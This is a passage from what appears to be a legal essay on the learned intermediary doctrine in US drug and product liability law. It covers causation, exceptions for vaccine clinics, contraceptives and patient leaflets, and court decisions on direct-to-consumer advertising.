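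Bexis's main objection is that heeding a drug warning can mean not using the drug at all. Someone who heeds a warning not to drive a mower along a slope can still use the mower. But if a drug carries a risk however carefully people take it, he argues, they can avoid the risk only by not taking it. Presuming that doctors heed warnings would then imply that no sensible doctor would prescribe the drug, yet sensible doctors prescribe many drugs with severe warnings. Some courts avoid this problem by presuming only that the doctor would have considered the new information. Bexis is right that the stronger presumption implies too much, but he leaves out ways to heed a warning while still prescribing the drug. A doctor can withhold it from the patients at highest risk, or order the sort of blood tests that Parke-Davis recommended for chloramphenicol.

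The presumption is often weak. Under Kansas law it disappears once the company offers credible evidence that the warning would not have changed the treatment, and the patient must then prove causation in the usual way. A doctor can defeat it by testifying firmly that he would have chosen the same treatment anyway. The presumption probably helps patients most when the doctor has died, cannot remember or is unsure.

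### The doctor who never read the warning

A stronger warning cannot help a patient if it never reaches her doctor. Somatics told the California court that Fidaleo had read none of the material it sent him, and that this broke the chain of causation. Groban said in a footnote that this argument was outside the question before the court. In another footnote, he left open how a doctor's negligence in reading warnings might affect the analysis.

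Bexis (2020) firmly maintains that a patient cannot prove causation if her doctor did not read the warning, and he has collected rulings to that effect from Indiana, Kansas and Louisiana. He says doctors quite often do not read warnings, because they are busy, learn about risks from their training, and do not bother with labels for products they know well. A federal judge in California took the same view of causation in *Canty v. DePuy* in September 2024, the one outright win on the list from Reed Smith's lawyers. The surgeon could not recall any document or statement from the company that he had relied on when he chose an orthopaedic implant. Boranian writes that he does not see how anyone could have decided otherwise.

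A doctor who doesn't read the label may still learn about risks in other ways. The surgeon in *Canty* had worked as a consultant for DePuy and sat on one of its panels of surgeons, so the company could have warned him without a label. The judge thought this was too little evidence to take to a jury. But a doctor who ignores a leaflet might still pay attention to a letter marked urgent or a warning from a colleague. If an unread warning always ended the case, a company could benefit from putting its warnings where doctors seldom look, such as the product cards in *Cornish*. It is better to ask whether a reasonable warning would have reached the particular doctor by any route, though sometimes it would not have.

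### The chain as a formula

The whole argument about causation can be written as a formula:

chance that a better warning prevents the injury = r × [d + (1 − d) × c × p]

- r is the chance that the doctor learns of the warning.
- d is the chance that a doctor who learns of it withholds the product.
- c is the chance that a doctor who still recommends the product passes the warning on.
- p is the chance that a patient who hears it declines.

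The brackets contain the two ways the patient can avoid the product. Either the doctor withholds it, or he recommends it and she refuses. Courts that look only at the prescribing decision leave out her refusal, which leaves only r × d. Researchers have measured some of these rates among real doctors. The same chain could also start with an AI's disclosure.

Suppose that r = 0.5, d = 0.1, c = 0.6 and p = 0.2, which are invented numbers. The second way contributes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.108. Adding 0.1 for the doctors who withhold the product gives 0.208, and halving that because half of doctors never learn of the warning gives 0.104. If only the doctor's decision counts, the figure is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. In this example, the narrow rule leaves out slightly more than half of the injuries that a better warning would prevent.

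The other disputes can be put in the same terms. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Situation | r | d | c | p | Doctor's decision only | Patient's refusal counts too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.104 |
| Court presumes the doctor would have learned of the warning | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.208 |
| Doctor would never have learned of it | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
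| Doctor would always prescribe and always tell | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |

The last row resembles Himes's argument. Fidaleo would not have changed his decision, so d is zero and Himes loses under the narrow rule, whatever else she proves. Under the broader rule, if he would certainly have told her about the warning, her case depends on whether he would have learned of it and whether a prudent patient would have refused the treatment.

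Courts ask only whether causation is more likely than not. In the Middle District of Florida's *Thelen v. Somatics, LLC* (2023), the verdict form offered yes-or-no answers about what jurors found "from a preponderance of the evidence." A claimant who had only the figures in the first row would lose under either rule, because 0.104 is far below one half. Among 1,000 injured patients in that position, a better warning would have spared about 104, yet the company might owe nothing to any of them. Real claimants bring evidence about their own doctors, which can change the figures substantially, as the last row shows. A jury may also consider each link separately. If jurors think it 70% likely that the doctor would have learned of a warning, 70% likely that he would have passed it on and 70% likely that the patient would have declined, each link is more likely than not. The chance of all three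 is only about 34%, but Groban's opinion contains no instruction to multiply the probabilities.

The formula also leaves out injuries prevented by closer monitoring. A warned doctor might prescribe the same drug but watch the patient more closely. Herr reports that Alabama's Supreme Court, answering a question from a federal appeals court, allowed a patient to recover damages on that basis. If closer monitoring prevented 30% of the injuries among patients who still take the drug after their doctor learns of the warning, the chance of preventing the injury in the invented example would rise from 0.104 to about 0.22. Carney Love's case was partly of this kind, since the blood tests that Wolf never ordered might have caught her anemia earlier even if she had still taken the drug.

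## When is warning an expert not enough?

A warning to doctors does not help a patient who has no doctor. West Yellowstone, Montana, had no doctor in March 1963, when a pharmacist gave out doses of Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic there. Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took the vaccine and within thirty days had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. His lawsuit produced the oldest exception to the learned intermediary doctrine. Some courts later added exceptions for contraceptives and for drugs that must come with a patient leaflet.

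### Vaccination with no doctor present

The vaccine contained live virus, and Wyeth had made it as intended. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the US Surgeon General had announced six months earlier that this type of vaccine carried a risk of less than one case of polio per million doses, mostly among adults. His advisers recommended that mass campaigns give it only to children. The Wyeth salesman who managed the local campaign told the area's medical society about the announcement, and Wyeth put an insert with every 100-dose bottle. But nobody told the pharmacist, and he did not read the insert. Davis saw only posters urging people to "KO Polio", and he testified that the advertising had convinced him it was his civic duty to take part.

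Merrill, writing for the majority, accepted that a warning to the prescribing doctor is ordinarily enough. But these clinics gave the vaccine to "all comers", and no doctor weighed the risk for each person. The medical society had decided that vaccination was good for the public, but Merrill held that neither the society nor Wyeth could decide for Davis whether to take a personal risk. Wyeth had to warn people itself or require the society to do so. It could have used posters, advertisements, spoken warnings, or forms for people to read and sign. Hamlin dissented because Wyeth had told the society about the risk and the society was in charge. His view would make the society the learned intermediary, although nobody there had considered whether Davis needed the vaccine.

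Wyeth also argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to matter. The judges replied that Davis's risk of catching polio without the vaccine was about the same, because officials expected 0.9 cases per million people over 20 in 1962. Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, criticises this comparison, and it seems mistaken. The 0.9 figure covered one year, while a vaccine can protect for many years. At the same rate, Davis's risk over twenty years would have been about 18 in a million, though his dose protected against only one of the three types of polio. The vaccine may well have been worth the risk for him. That is a reason to doubt that a warning would have changed his mind, but a weaker reason to withhold one. Merrill did not make Davis prove that he would have refused the vaccine if warned. At the new trial, Wyeth would be liable if its vaccine had caused his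 polio and he had taken it without knowing the risk.

Six years later Wisdom relied on *Davis* in Anita Reyes's case, though Wyeth had taken no active part in running her clinic. Lenore Wiley, the nurse who gave Anita the vaccine, testified that she had read Wyeth's warning but that nurses there did not pass such warnings on. Anita's mother, whose main language was Spanish, signed a form that released the state from liability but contained no warning. Hall observes that Wisdom could have ruled for Wyeth, since the company had told the health workers everything and they had at least two chances to tell the mother. But Wisdom did not consider Wiley's knowledge of the danger enough, because nobody at the clinic was responsible for deciding whether Anita should take the risk.

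A warning might have given the family another option. By the time of the trial, some local paediatricians had begun giving infants a killed-virus vaccine first, to build their antibodies. Judge Wisdom presumed that the mother would have acted on a warning. Wyeth could point out that she returned to the clinic for two more doses after Anita fell ill, but nobody had told her about the danger at that point either.

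The exception depends more on how a clinic works than on who gives the dose. Hall cites a 1989 federal ruling from West Virginia that treated a public clinic's nurse as a learned intermediary because she had discussed the vaccine with the patient and made a considered medical judgment. If a doctor gives the same vaccine during an office visit, the ordinary rule applies. The clinic doesn't have to be part of a mass campaign for the exception to apply. In a later suit against the vaccine maker Lederle, the Fifth Circuit noted that the clinic in *Reyes* had not been conducting the same sort of mass inoculation as the one in *Davis*.

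Hall calls this the clearest and most widely accepted exception, but it has had strong critics. The Cato Institute's *Vaccines Product Liability* (1985) accused judges such as Wisdom of unwittingly threatening public health to help a few badly injured people. A poster or a sentence on a form costs little, but damages for paralysis can seriously burden a company that sells a cheap vaccine. In 1986, as vaccine lawsuits multiplied, Congress set up a no-fault compensation fund for injuries from childhood vaccines and restricted lawsuits against their makers. The exception still exists, but it therefore matters less now for children like Anita Reyes.

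### Contraceptives and the yearly visit

Carole MacDonald was 26 when her gynaecologist first prescribed Ortho-Novum, a contraceptive pill, in September 1973. He renewed the prescription once a year. A label on the dispenser warned of "abnormal blood clotting which can be fatal", and a booklet added that clots could damage the brain. Neither contained the word "stroke". In July 1976 a clot blocked an artery in her brain, destroying about a fifth of the tissue and leaving her permanently disabled.

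In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1985), the jury found that Ortho had adequately warned MacDonald's gynaecologist but not MacDonald herself. Warning the doctor is ordinarily enough, and the trial judge ruled for Ortho. The Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts restored the jury's verdict for MacDonald. Justice Abrams reasoned that a healthy woman choosing a contraceptive takes an active part in the decision, while her doctor's role is relatively passive. A patient who sees her doctor once a year has few chances to ask questions and cannot be expected to remember everything he told her. Ortho could easily reach her in writing, as it already did under FDA rules. It therefore had to tell her about the nature, gravity and likelihood of side effects, and advise her to ask a doctor about any concerns.

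O'Connor dissented, listing more than a dozen courts that had applied the ordinary rule to the pill. He pointed out that a doctor must still judge whether the pill is medically suitable for the patient and tell her about the material risks, which is a good answer to the argument about active choice. Abrams thought that patients who need a drug to treat an illness usually have little or no part in the decision. That contrast is much weaker after *Himes*, because if a severely depressed patient makes the final decision about ECT, active choice does not distinguish the pill from treatments for illness.

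The yearly visits are a better reason for the exception. While she was on the pill, MacDonald had two episodes of numbness in her hand and did not tell her gynaecologist, who could therefore do little about them. Ortho took her silence as a sign that she would not have heeded a better warning. But a woman who had read that the pill could cause a stroke might have realised that she should call her doctor about the numbness.

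The US Supreme Court refused to hear Ortho's appeal, which left in place awards of $800,000 to MacDonald and $50,000 to her husband, according to the Pink Sheet's *Ortho-Novum Product Liability Suit*. Few courts have followed the decision. In 2004 Hall described the contraceptive exception as a minority rule; besides *MacDonald*, he cites federal trial rulings from Michigan and Wisconsin. Some courts have refused to extend the exception to devices that a doctor inserts. Plaintiffs in Massachusetts still rely on *MacDonald*, however. Hoffman (2016) describes one such suit, which alleged that a company had not adequately warned of an increased risk of a fatal blood clot.

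### When the FDA requires a leaflet

Alpha Edwards's husband died of a heart attack after smoking while wearing two Habitrol nicotine patches. The maker, Basel, had told doctors that a large overdose could stop a patient's breathing or, less often, his heart, but it told patients in a leaflet only that an overdose "might cause you to faint". The FDA required a leaflet, and the courts assumed that the agency had approved this one.

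In Oklahoma, warning doctors is not enough when the FDA requires a drug company to warn patients directly. In *Edwards v. Basel Pharmaceutical* (1997), the Tenth Circuit asked the Oklahoma Supreme Court whether a company meets its duty to patients by following the FDA's rules for the patient leaflet. The state court answered that the leaflet must also satisfy Oklahoma's own law on warnings, because FDA standards are only a minimum. The Tenth Circuit applied this answer and reversed part of the trial judge's decision.

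Courts disagree about this exception, and some do not recognise it. Delaware's Supreme Court and a federal court in New Jersey have held that a company does enough by giving patients the FDA-approved leaflet. In Oklahoma, the exception exists alongside the general rule. Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All Part 3* cites *Edwards* itself as authority for applying the doctrine to prescription drugs.

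The exception fits oddly with the other two because judges can apply it without asking whether the patient had a good doctor. Hall suggests that they are deferring to the FDA's judgment that doctors may not be effective intermediaries for certain drugs. That judgment is plausible for nicotine patches, because a doctor can decide whether a smoker should use them but will not be there when the patient puts on a second patch or lights a cigarette. The patient has to know about the danger himself, and he may take a warning about fainting much less seriously than one about death.

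### The general test in section 6(d)

The part of section 6(d) on warning patients gives courts a more general test for these cases, which is whether the company had reason to know that health-care providers could not act on its warning. In *Perez*, the Supreme Court of New Jersey describes a lower court as reading the official comments to mean that a company may have to warn patients when the doctor has a "diminished role as an evaluator or decision maker".

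*Davis* fits this test as easily as *Reyes* does. Franklin knew how the Montana clinic would work because he had helped set it up. Wyeth was less involved in the Texas clinic, but Judge Wisdom held it to an expert's knowledge of how its industry distributes drugs.

The test gives a less certain answer for MacDonald. In September 1973, her gynaecologist could have reduced the risk by refusing to prescribe the pill or by explaining what a clot in the brain meant, but he was much less able to reduce it in the months between visits. For a nicotine patch, an FDA order to warn patients is good evidence, but not proof, that doctors alone cannot control the danger. Section 6(d) therefore covers the main idea behind all three exceptions but may not produce the same results.

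Hall thinks exceptions for particular products are both too narrow and too broad. They don't cover new ways of selling drugs, such as online prescribing, and they can expose a company to liability even when the patient had a capable doctor. A test based on what the professional could do avoids both problems, but it is harder to apply when a doctor could have acted and didn't. Dr. Wolf knew about chloramphenicol's danger and saw Carney Love himself, so he could have protected her. Parke-Davis would not have had to warn her just because he was careless. It is less clear what a company must do if it learns that many doctors are too busy to discuss its drug's risks.

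### Relying on a buyer outside medicine

Many other products also reach people through someone who knows more about the danger than they do. Under the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, a supplier can sometimes meet its duty to the end user by relying on a knowledgeable buyer to warn people further down the chain. The rule comes from comment n to section 388 of the second Restatement. The supplier must have good grounds to expect its warning to get through to the people who need it to stay safe. Courts weigh:

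- how serious the harm could be and how likely it is;
- how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, given its knowledge, reputation and incentives;
- how difficult it would be for the supplier to warn users directly.

In *Persons v. Salomon*, a 1990 California case, an appeals court held that a ski binding company had done enough by warning a rental shop instead of individual skiers. The bindings might not release properly if a skier wore untreated plastic boots, and the company had taught the shop's staff how to recognise and treat these boots. The company had no effective way to reach the skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to protect them.

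A related rule protects companies that sell raw materials in bulk. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), people with breast implants sued a company that had supplied silicone compounds to the implants' maker. A California appeals court held that a supplier owes no duty to the finished product's users if the material is not inherently dangerous, the buyer is sophisticated and substantially changes the material, and the supplier has only a limited role in creating the product. Without this rule, a supplier of sand or silicone might have to become an expert on everything its customers made. The rule would not protect a company that sold asbestos, because asbestos is inherently dangerous.

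William Webb handled asbestos-cement pipe as a warehouseman and truck driver between 1969 and 1979. The pipe left a dusty residue and had no warning label. In January 2011 doctors diagnosed him with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by breathing in asbestos fibres. Johns-Manville, the country's oldest and largest maker of asbestos products, had manufactured the pipe. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, and traces of it got into the pipe through recycled scraps. A jury put 49% of the fault on Johns-Manville and 18% on Special Electric, but the trial judge overturned the verdict against Special Electric.

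The Supreme Court of California's *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc* (2016) held that the evidence supported the jury's verdict. Corrigan adopted the Restatement's approach and put the burden of proof on the supplier, which must show that:

1. it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was aware or should have been aware of the specific danger; and
2. it actually relied on the buyer to warn others, and this reliance was reasonable.

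Special Electric had not proved either point. The evidence conflicted on whether it had consistently warned Johns-Manville. Johns-Manville had known about asbestos hazards since the 1930s, but nobody had shown that it knew how much more dangerous crocidolite was than other kinds of asbestos. One Special Electric salesman had told customers that crocidolite was safer. There was no evidence that Special Electric had actually relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone, and a former Johns-Manville employee testified that the company had failed to warn its own workers before the mid-1970s.

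Corrigan's test for reasonable reliance is fairly demanding. A company that sells something extremely dangerous may have to ask how its buyer warns people, and it cannot ignore signs that the buyer may not warn them. Corrigan also made some allowance for practical difficulties. A supplier may be unable to identify the people who will use the finished product, and a jury may infer reliance from past business dealings when nobody can prove it directly.

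Chief Justice Cantil-Sakauye agreed with the result but objected to letting a supplier stay silent because its buyer *should* know about a danger. Johns-Manville looked like an obvious expert, yet the asbestos it mined in Quebec was much less dangerous than the kind it was buying. She feared that each company in a chain might assume that the next one already knew. Corrigan replied that suppliers don't need to tell buyers what they already know. Cantil-Sakauye seems to have the better argument, at least for direct buyers, because a warning in a sales contract or on a bag costs very little and removes the need to guess what the buyer knows.

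### Why doctors get the benefit of the doubt

Special Electric had to prove things about Johns-Manville that Parke-Davis would not have had to prove about Dr. Wolf. A drug company that has adequately warned doctors does not have to show that it relied on a particular doctor or that the doctor had a good record of talking to patients.

Courts treat the medical system as a substitute for this proof. Medical training and licensing give them some reason to assume that a doctor can understand the warning, and prescription laws require the patient to get the drug through him. He also has a professional duty to learn about what he prescribes, consider the individual patient and disclose the material risks. In *Edwards*, Summers quoted a Kansas ruling that a company "may reasonably assume that the physician will exercise the informed judgment" these duties require.

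A legal duty to warn cannot fully explain why courts trust doctors as intermediaries, because Johns-Manville had one too. But Johns-Manville never met Webb and had no obligation to decide whether handling its pipe was in his interest. As Corrigan noted, a manufacturer may also keep quiet about a dangerous ingredient because a warning would make its product less attractive. A doctor owes duties to the patient he is treating and usually has less to gain from hiding a drug's risks. Courts have no similar reason to trust every industrial buyer, or every firm that deploys another company's AI model.

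Hall thinks courts should look at the facts in drug cases too. His argument is strongest where a company can see that the usual safeguards are missing, as Wyeth could in Montana. A court can infer something useful about doctors in general from their licensing, but much less about a particular consultation. Presuming that doctors will do their job spares courts a difficult inquiry in every case, and whether that is a good trade-off depends largely on how often doctors do it.

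### What an intermediary has to provide

Four conditions recur in these cases:

1. The expert is present when the user needs protection. West Yellowstone had no doctor at all, and MacDonald saw hers only once a year.
2. The expert judges the individual case. At Anita Reyes's clinic, nobody did.
3. The expert knows about the specific danger. Johns-Manville's long experience with asbestos did not show that it understood crocidolite.
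4. The maker has good reason to expect the expert to act, because of the expert's duties, incentives and record.

Outside medicine, courts may not require an expert to judge each person's case individually. A buyer can sometimes protect people by putting the same clear label on every pipe. A standard label would not have been enough for the patients at highest risk from the invented drug, who needed somebody to notice that they had poor kidney function and were already taking the second medicine.

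## Did advertising to patients undo the rule?

Courts developed the learned intermediary doctrine when drug companies advertised prescription drugs only to doctors. American companies began advertising to patients in print in 1981 and later on television. Spending on such direct-to-consumer advertising rose from $12 million in 1989 to $2.38 billion in 2001, according to figures reprinted in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (Davis, 2007). A company that has advertised on national television can hardly argue that it has no way to reach patients.

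New Jersey's highest court made an exception for advertised drugs in 1999, and West Virginia's highest court rejected the whole doctrine in 2007. Some legal scholars thought advertising had removed the justification for the doctrine. But no other state's highest court has adopted New Jersey's exception, and West Virginia's legislature has since restored the doctrine.

### Norplant and the *Perez* decision

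Norplant was a contraceptive that Wyeth began selling in the United States in 1990. Wyeth had also made the polio vaccine in *Davis* and *Reyes*. A doctor made a small cut in a woman's upper arm and placed six thin capsules under the skin. The capsules released a hormone that prevented pregnancy for up to five years, and a doctor then had to cut them out.

Saray Perez and other women sued Wyeth in New Jersey. They alleged that in 1991 the company had begun a massive advertising campaign on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, aimed at women rather than their doctors. They said the advertisements praised Norplant as simple and convenient, but never mentioned that removal could be painful and leave permanent scars. One study they cited found that 33% of women had difficult removals and 40% felt pain. In another, 52% of doctors reported complications. The trial judge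 dismissed five test cases under the learned intermediary doctrine, and an appeals court agreed. Because there had been no trial, the Supreme Court of New Jersey had to take the women's account as true.

Justice O'Hern, writing for five of the seven justices, went through the four reasons for the doctrine that Noah had listed. The old family doctor had mostly disappeared, he wrote, and the law of informed consent now left the decision to the patient. Managed care, in which insurers try to control the cost of treatment, had cut the time doctors spent with each patient. Companies that had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998 could obviously communicate with patients. O'Hern allowed that one reason, the complexity of drug information, might still apply. But he quoted an argument that companies could not both advertise drugs to the public and claim that the public could not understand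 the risks.

O'Hern's point about communication is hard to answer, but he dealt less well with the doctor's expertise. Noah's second reason was that doctors may be better placed to give patients meaningful information. O'Hern restated this as an old belief that patients did not need to give informed consent, which is a different claim and much easier to refute. A doctor's knowledge of a patient's medical history is just as useful after the patient has seen an advertisement.

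O'Hern was more persuasive about misleading advertisements. If Wyeth had informed only doctors, he wrote, the women would have had no claim based on a separate duty to warn patients. But he distinguished failing to inform patients from misinforming them while trying to sell them something. He cited *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), in which the same court let car buyers sue manufacturers they had not dealt with directly, partly because of the growth of mass advertising. On this view, a company that chooses to persuade patients must also tell them about the dangers.

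The exception is narrower than this reasoning might suggest. If a company follows the FDA's rules on advertising, labelling and warnings, New Jersey courts presume that it has met its duty to patients. A patient can rebut the presumption, but O'Hern expected compliance to be "virtually dispositive" unless the company had deliberately concealed a danger or failed to disclose one that it learned about later. So in most cases the patient would have to show that the advertisement broke federal rules.

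She would also have to prove causation. Wyeth pointed out that the five women had not said that its advertising influenced them, though several later filed statements about advertisements they had seen. O'Hern sent the cases back to the trial court to decide whether the advertising had violated FDA requirements and, if so, whether the violation was a "substantial factor" in the women's injuries. He refused to hold that a doctor's decision to prescribe always prevents a misleading advertisement from being a legal cause of an injury. For example, a diabetic patient might ask for an advertised drug that is especially dangerous for diabetics, and an overworked doctor might prescribe it without asking whether she has diabetes. O'Hern thought a jury should be able to divide responsibility between the doctor and the company in such a case.

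This is a sensible answer for that patient, but Norplant was a poor basis for the exception, as O'Hern almost conceded. A woman needed an operation to get it, so her doctor had to be closely involved. Pollock, dissenting with one other justice, called the majority's account a "phantom record" because it relied on worries about supermarket pharmacies, compliant doctors and internet prescribing that had nothing to do with the case.

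Pollock's main objection was that New Jersey's legislature had already settled the question. A 1987 statute required courts to judge warnings about prescription drugs by what the prescribing doctor would ordinarily know. It also required them to consult an official committee statement, which described the warning as "owed to the physician." O'Hern replied that advertising to patients was only beginning in 1987 and that the statute did not fix the doctrine's limits. Pollock answered that the FDA had publicly debated such advertising before then and had lifted a voluntary moratorium on it in 1985. Pollock seems to have been right about the statute. He also complained that the parties had no chance to argue about the presumption that greatly softened the decision.

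The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result on Norplant earlier the same year, under Texas law. It held that the doctrine applied as long as there was a doctor-patient relationship, whether or not the company had advertised.

### West Virginia rejects the doctrine, then restores it

The West Virginia case concerned Nancy Gellner, who died after taking Propulsid. Her doctor had prescribed the drug and given her some free samples from Janssen's sales representatives. Before trial, Janssen asked the state's highest court to stop her estate from arguing that the company should have warned her personally. The court refused by three votes to two. Chief Justice Davis held that drug companies had the same duty to warn consumers as any other manufacturer.

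Davis agreed with O'Hern that advertising had undermined the reasons for the doctrine. She noted that only four state high courts had adopted the doctrine since television advertising began growing quickly in 1997, and she thought none of them had properly considered the change. But she went further than O'Hern by applying her ruling to every prescription drug, whether or not the company had advertised it. Her opinion does not describe any Propulsid advertisement that Gellner saw.

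She gave several reasons for such a broad ruling. Courts had already made so many exceptions that she saw no benefit in adopting the rule along with all of them. If companies could warn patients in those exceptional cases, they could probably warn patients generally. The companies also made money from the drugs and knew the dangers, while patients bore the risk. Finally, West Virginia law already allowed a jury to divide liability between a doctor and a company, so a careful company would not have to pay for a doctor's mistake.

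An exception for clinics without doctors does not show that companies should also have to directly warn patients who have good doctors. The argument about dividing liability is stronger because it addresses a real worry that a duty to warn patients would make companies pay for doctors' failures. It does not address other worries, including that badly written warnings could frighten patients away from useful drugs.

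Davis also argued that the doctrine had less support than courts usually claimed. She counted 22 states that had adopted it through their highest court or by statute, leaving out lower-court rulings and federal courts' predictions of what a state would do. Five years later the Texas Supreme Court counted at least 35 states, including some whose highest courts had only cited the doctrine favourably. Both counts are defensible, but West Virginia looks much less unusual under the first.

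West Virginia's judges soon showed less enthusiasm for her decision. In *White v. Wyeth* (2010) they remarked that heavy federal regulation weakened the effect of marketing on patients' drug purchases. The legislature then restored the doctrine with a law that took effect on 17 May 2016 and did not apply retroactively, according to Reed Smith. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *West Virginia Code §55-7-30*, a claimant must prove two things:

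1. the company "acted unreasonably" in failing to give reasonable warnings to health-care providers who were in a position to reduce the risk; and
2. this failure was a proximate, or legally sufficient, cause of the harm.

The first condition is drawn from the Restatement's section 6(d), but the statute omits the duty to warn patients directly when their doctors cannot act. It also states the legislature's intent to "allow the development of a learned intermediary doctrine." A court could read those words as permission to recognise exceptions, such as one for a clinic with no doctor, but could less easily use them to bring back Davis's general duty to warn patients.

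### Why Texas and Arizona refused an advertising exception

Texas nearly adopted a version of New Jersey's exception. Patricia Hamilton developed a lupus-like illness while taking Remicade, which her doctors had prescribed for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. She and her husband sued the drug's maker, Centocor, partly over a video that they said was misleading about its risks. All her doctors knew that Remicade could cause such an illness. Two testified that they had warned her, but she denied it. The jury found Centocor 85% responsible, and the trial judge ordered it to pay about $4.8 million. In 2010 an appeals court upheld most of the judgment, holding that a company could not rely on good warnings to doctors if it had misled the patient directly.

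The Texas Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton*, Green (2012) formally adopted the doctrine for prescription drugs and refused, on the facts of the case, to make an exception for advertising. GRSM's *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Advertising Exception to Learned Intermediary Doctrine* quotes his reasons, which included that patients still needed a prescription and that federal and state rules already governed advertising.

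The facts also made this a weak case for an exception. According to the Texas Lawbook, Thomas Hamilton had first heard of Remicade in a news report, and Patricia had decided with her doctor to take it before she saw the video. The video could not have persuaded her to start, though it might have affected whether she continued. Mondaq's *Direct-To-Consumer Advertising And The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2012) stresses that Green left room for an exception in a future case. Such a case might involve a patient who asked for a drug because of a misleading advertisement.

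The Texas Medical Association, the state's main doctors' organisation, did not want the court to adopt the doctrine. It and two allied groups argued that drug companies should have to warn anyone they could expect their products to endanger. Under the doctrine, the doctor is the obvious person to sue when the company's warning was good. The association's position suggests that doctors were less worried about companies talking to their patients than judges had assumed, but it does not show that patients would be better off without the doctrine.

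Arizona's case involved something closer to a misleading advertisement. Amanda Watts, a teenager with acne, received a discount card for Solodyn from her medical provider. The card said the safety of taking the drug for more than 12 weeks had "not been studied" and was unknown. But the maker, Medicis, linked long-term use of the active ingredient to lupus in its information for prescribers. Watts took Solodyn for 20 weeks, and for another 20 about two years later. In October 2010 doctors diagnosed her with lupus and hepatitis. She recovered from the hepatitis, but doctors expect her to have lupus for life.

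In *Watts v. Medicis Pharmaceutical Corp* (2016), the Supreme Court of Arizona declined to follow either New Jersey or West Virginia. The judges thought section 6(d) already gave patients enough protection. They also rejected a lower court's view that the doctrine conflicted with Arizona's system for dividing liability. They explained that the system divides damages among people who are at fault, and a company that has properly warned the doctor is not at fault. A state can therefore have both the doctrine and such a system, though Davis could reply that this does not show why a state needs the doctrine.

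Section 6(d) is a poor substitute for an advertising exception because it depends on what the doctor was able to do, not on what the company told the patient. If Watts's doctor had received a clear warning and had time to discuss it, section 6(d) would not have required Medicis to correct a misleading card.

But the same judges let Watts sue over the card under Arizona's consumer-fraud law. They held that prescription drugs count as merchandise under the law and that she did not need to have bought the drug directly from Medicis. They did not decide whether the card was legally an advertisement or whether federal law barred the claim. Such a claim addresses O'Hern's best argument without changing the learned intermediary doctrine. A drug company has no general duty to warn patients, but it can be liable if it deceives them. The patient must still prove that the deception injured her, and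 not every state's consumer-fraud law covers prescription drugs this way.

### How much of the doctrine eroded?

Advertising to patients did little to undo the rule. When the Arizona court decided *Watts*, only New Jersey had adopted an advertising exception. In *Dearinger*, a later case about Cialis, the Ninth Circuit asked Washington's highest court whether the state recognised such an exception, and in 2022 the court answered that it did not. A federal judge in Texas had accepted an exception in March 2012, but only by relying on the appeals court decision in the Hamiltons' case, which the Texas Supreme Court reversed later that year.

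Reed Smith's lawyers now count 40 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, in which the highest court or the legislature has accepted the doctrine. They use looser criteria than Davis did when she counted 22, so the two figures do not show that support has almost doubled. But states have clearly moved towards the doctrine since her 2007 decision. Texas, Arizona and West Virginia itself have all adopted it.

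New Jersey's exception survives, but the state's courts still start from the ordinary rule. In *Hrymoc v. Ethicon* (2021), a pelvic mesh case, an appeals court wrote that the prescribing doctor has the "primary responsibility" for advising patients about risks and benefits. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the result in 2023 on other grounds. Reed Smith even cites *Perez* as authority for the doctrine, because O'Hern accepted that the doctrine applied to a product that was part drug and part device.

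Advertising probably changed the doctrine so little because *Perez* and *Karl* were most persuasive against its weakest justification, that drug companies cannot reach patients. Neither decision showed that companies can do the doctor's job of deciding whether a drug suits a particular patient. Most judges could therefore accept that advertising had changed medicine and still see a good reason to direct the main warning to the doctor.

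Advertising has some effect on what doctors prescribe. Experiments show that patients can influence doctors by asking for a drug by name. O'Hern was right that a doctor may write a prescription without having chosen the drug in the ordinary sense.

### What federal law requires of an advertisement

Courts that refuse an advertising exception often rely on federal regulation to protect patients. The FDA requires advertisements to present a drug's risks and benefits with "fair balance". A print advertisement must also include a "brief summary" of side effects, effectiveness and conditions that rule the drug out. These summaries are long because they must cover all the risks in the drug's approved labelling.

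Such a summary would be impractical in a television advertisement lasting 30 or 60 seconds. Before 1997, companies often avoided the requirement by naming a drug without saying what it was for. One advertisement for the allergy drug Claritin showed a hot-air balloon floating by while a voice told viewers to ask their doctors about the drug. Many viewers did not know what Claritin treated.

In August 1997 the FDA issued draft guidance that made it much easier to advertise on television and radio. A broadcast advertisement still had to contain a "major statement" of the drug's most important risks. But instead of including the full summary, the company could make "adequate provision" for people to get the labelling elsewhere. The guidance described four ways of directing people to it, which companies were to use together:

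- a toll-free telephone number;
- another source for people without internet access, such as a print advertisement;
- advice to ask a doctor or pharmacist;
- a web address.

Since November 2024, another FDA rule has required companies to present the major statement clearly, conspicuously and neutrally. On television, they must give it in speech and on-screen text at the same time.

These rules can prevent some of the harm that worried O'Hern, but they do not compensate anybody. The FDA generally does not approve advertisements in advance, so it may object only after millions of people have seen a misleading one. It can make the company stop, but a patient who has already taken the drug still needs a claim under state law. In New Jersey she can use a breach of the FDA's rules to overcome the presumption in the company's favour. In most other states she would have to rely on a consumer-fraud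 law or show that the company failed to warn her doctor.

### The federal crackdown since September 2025

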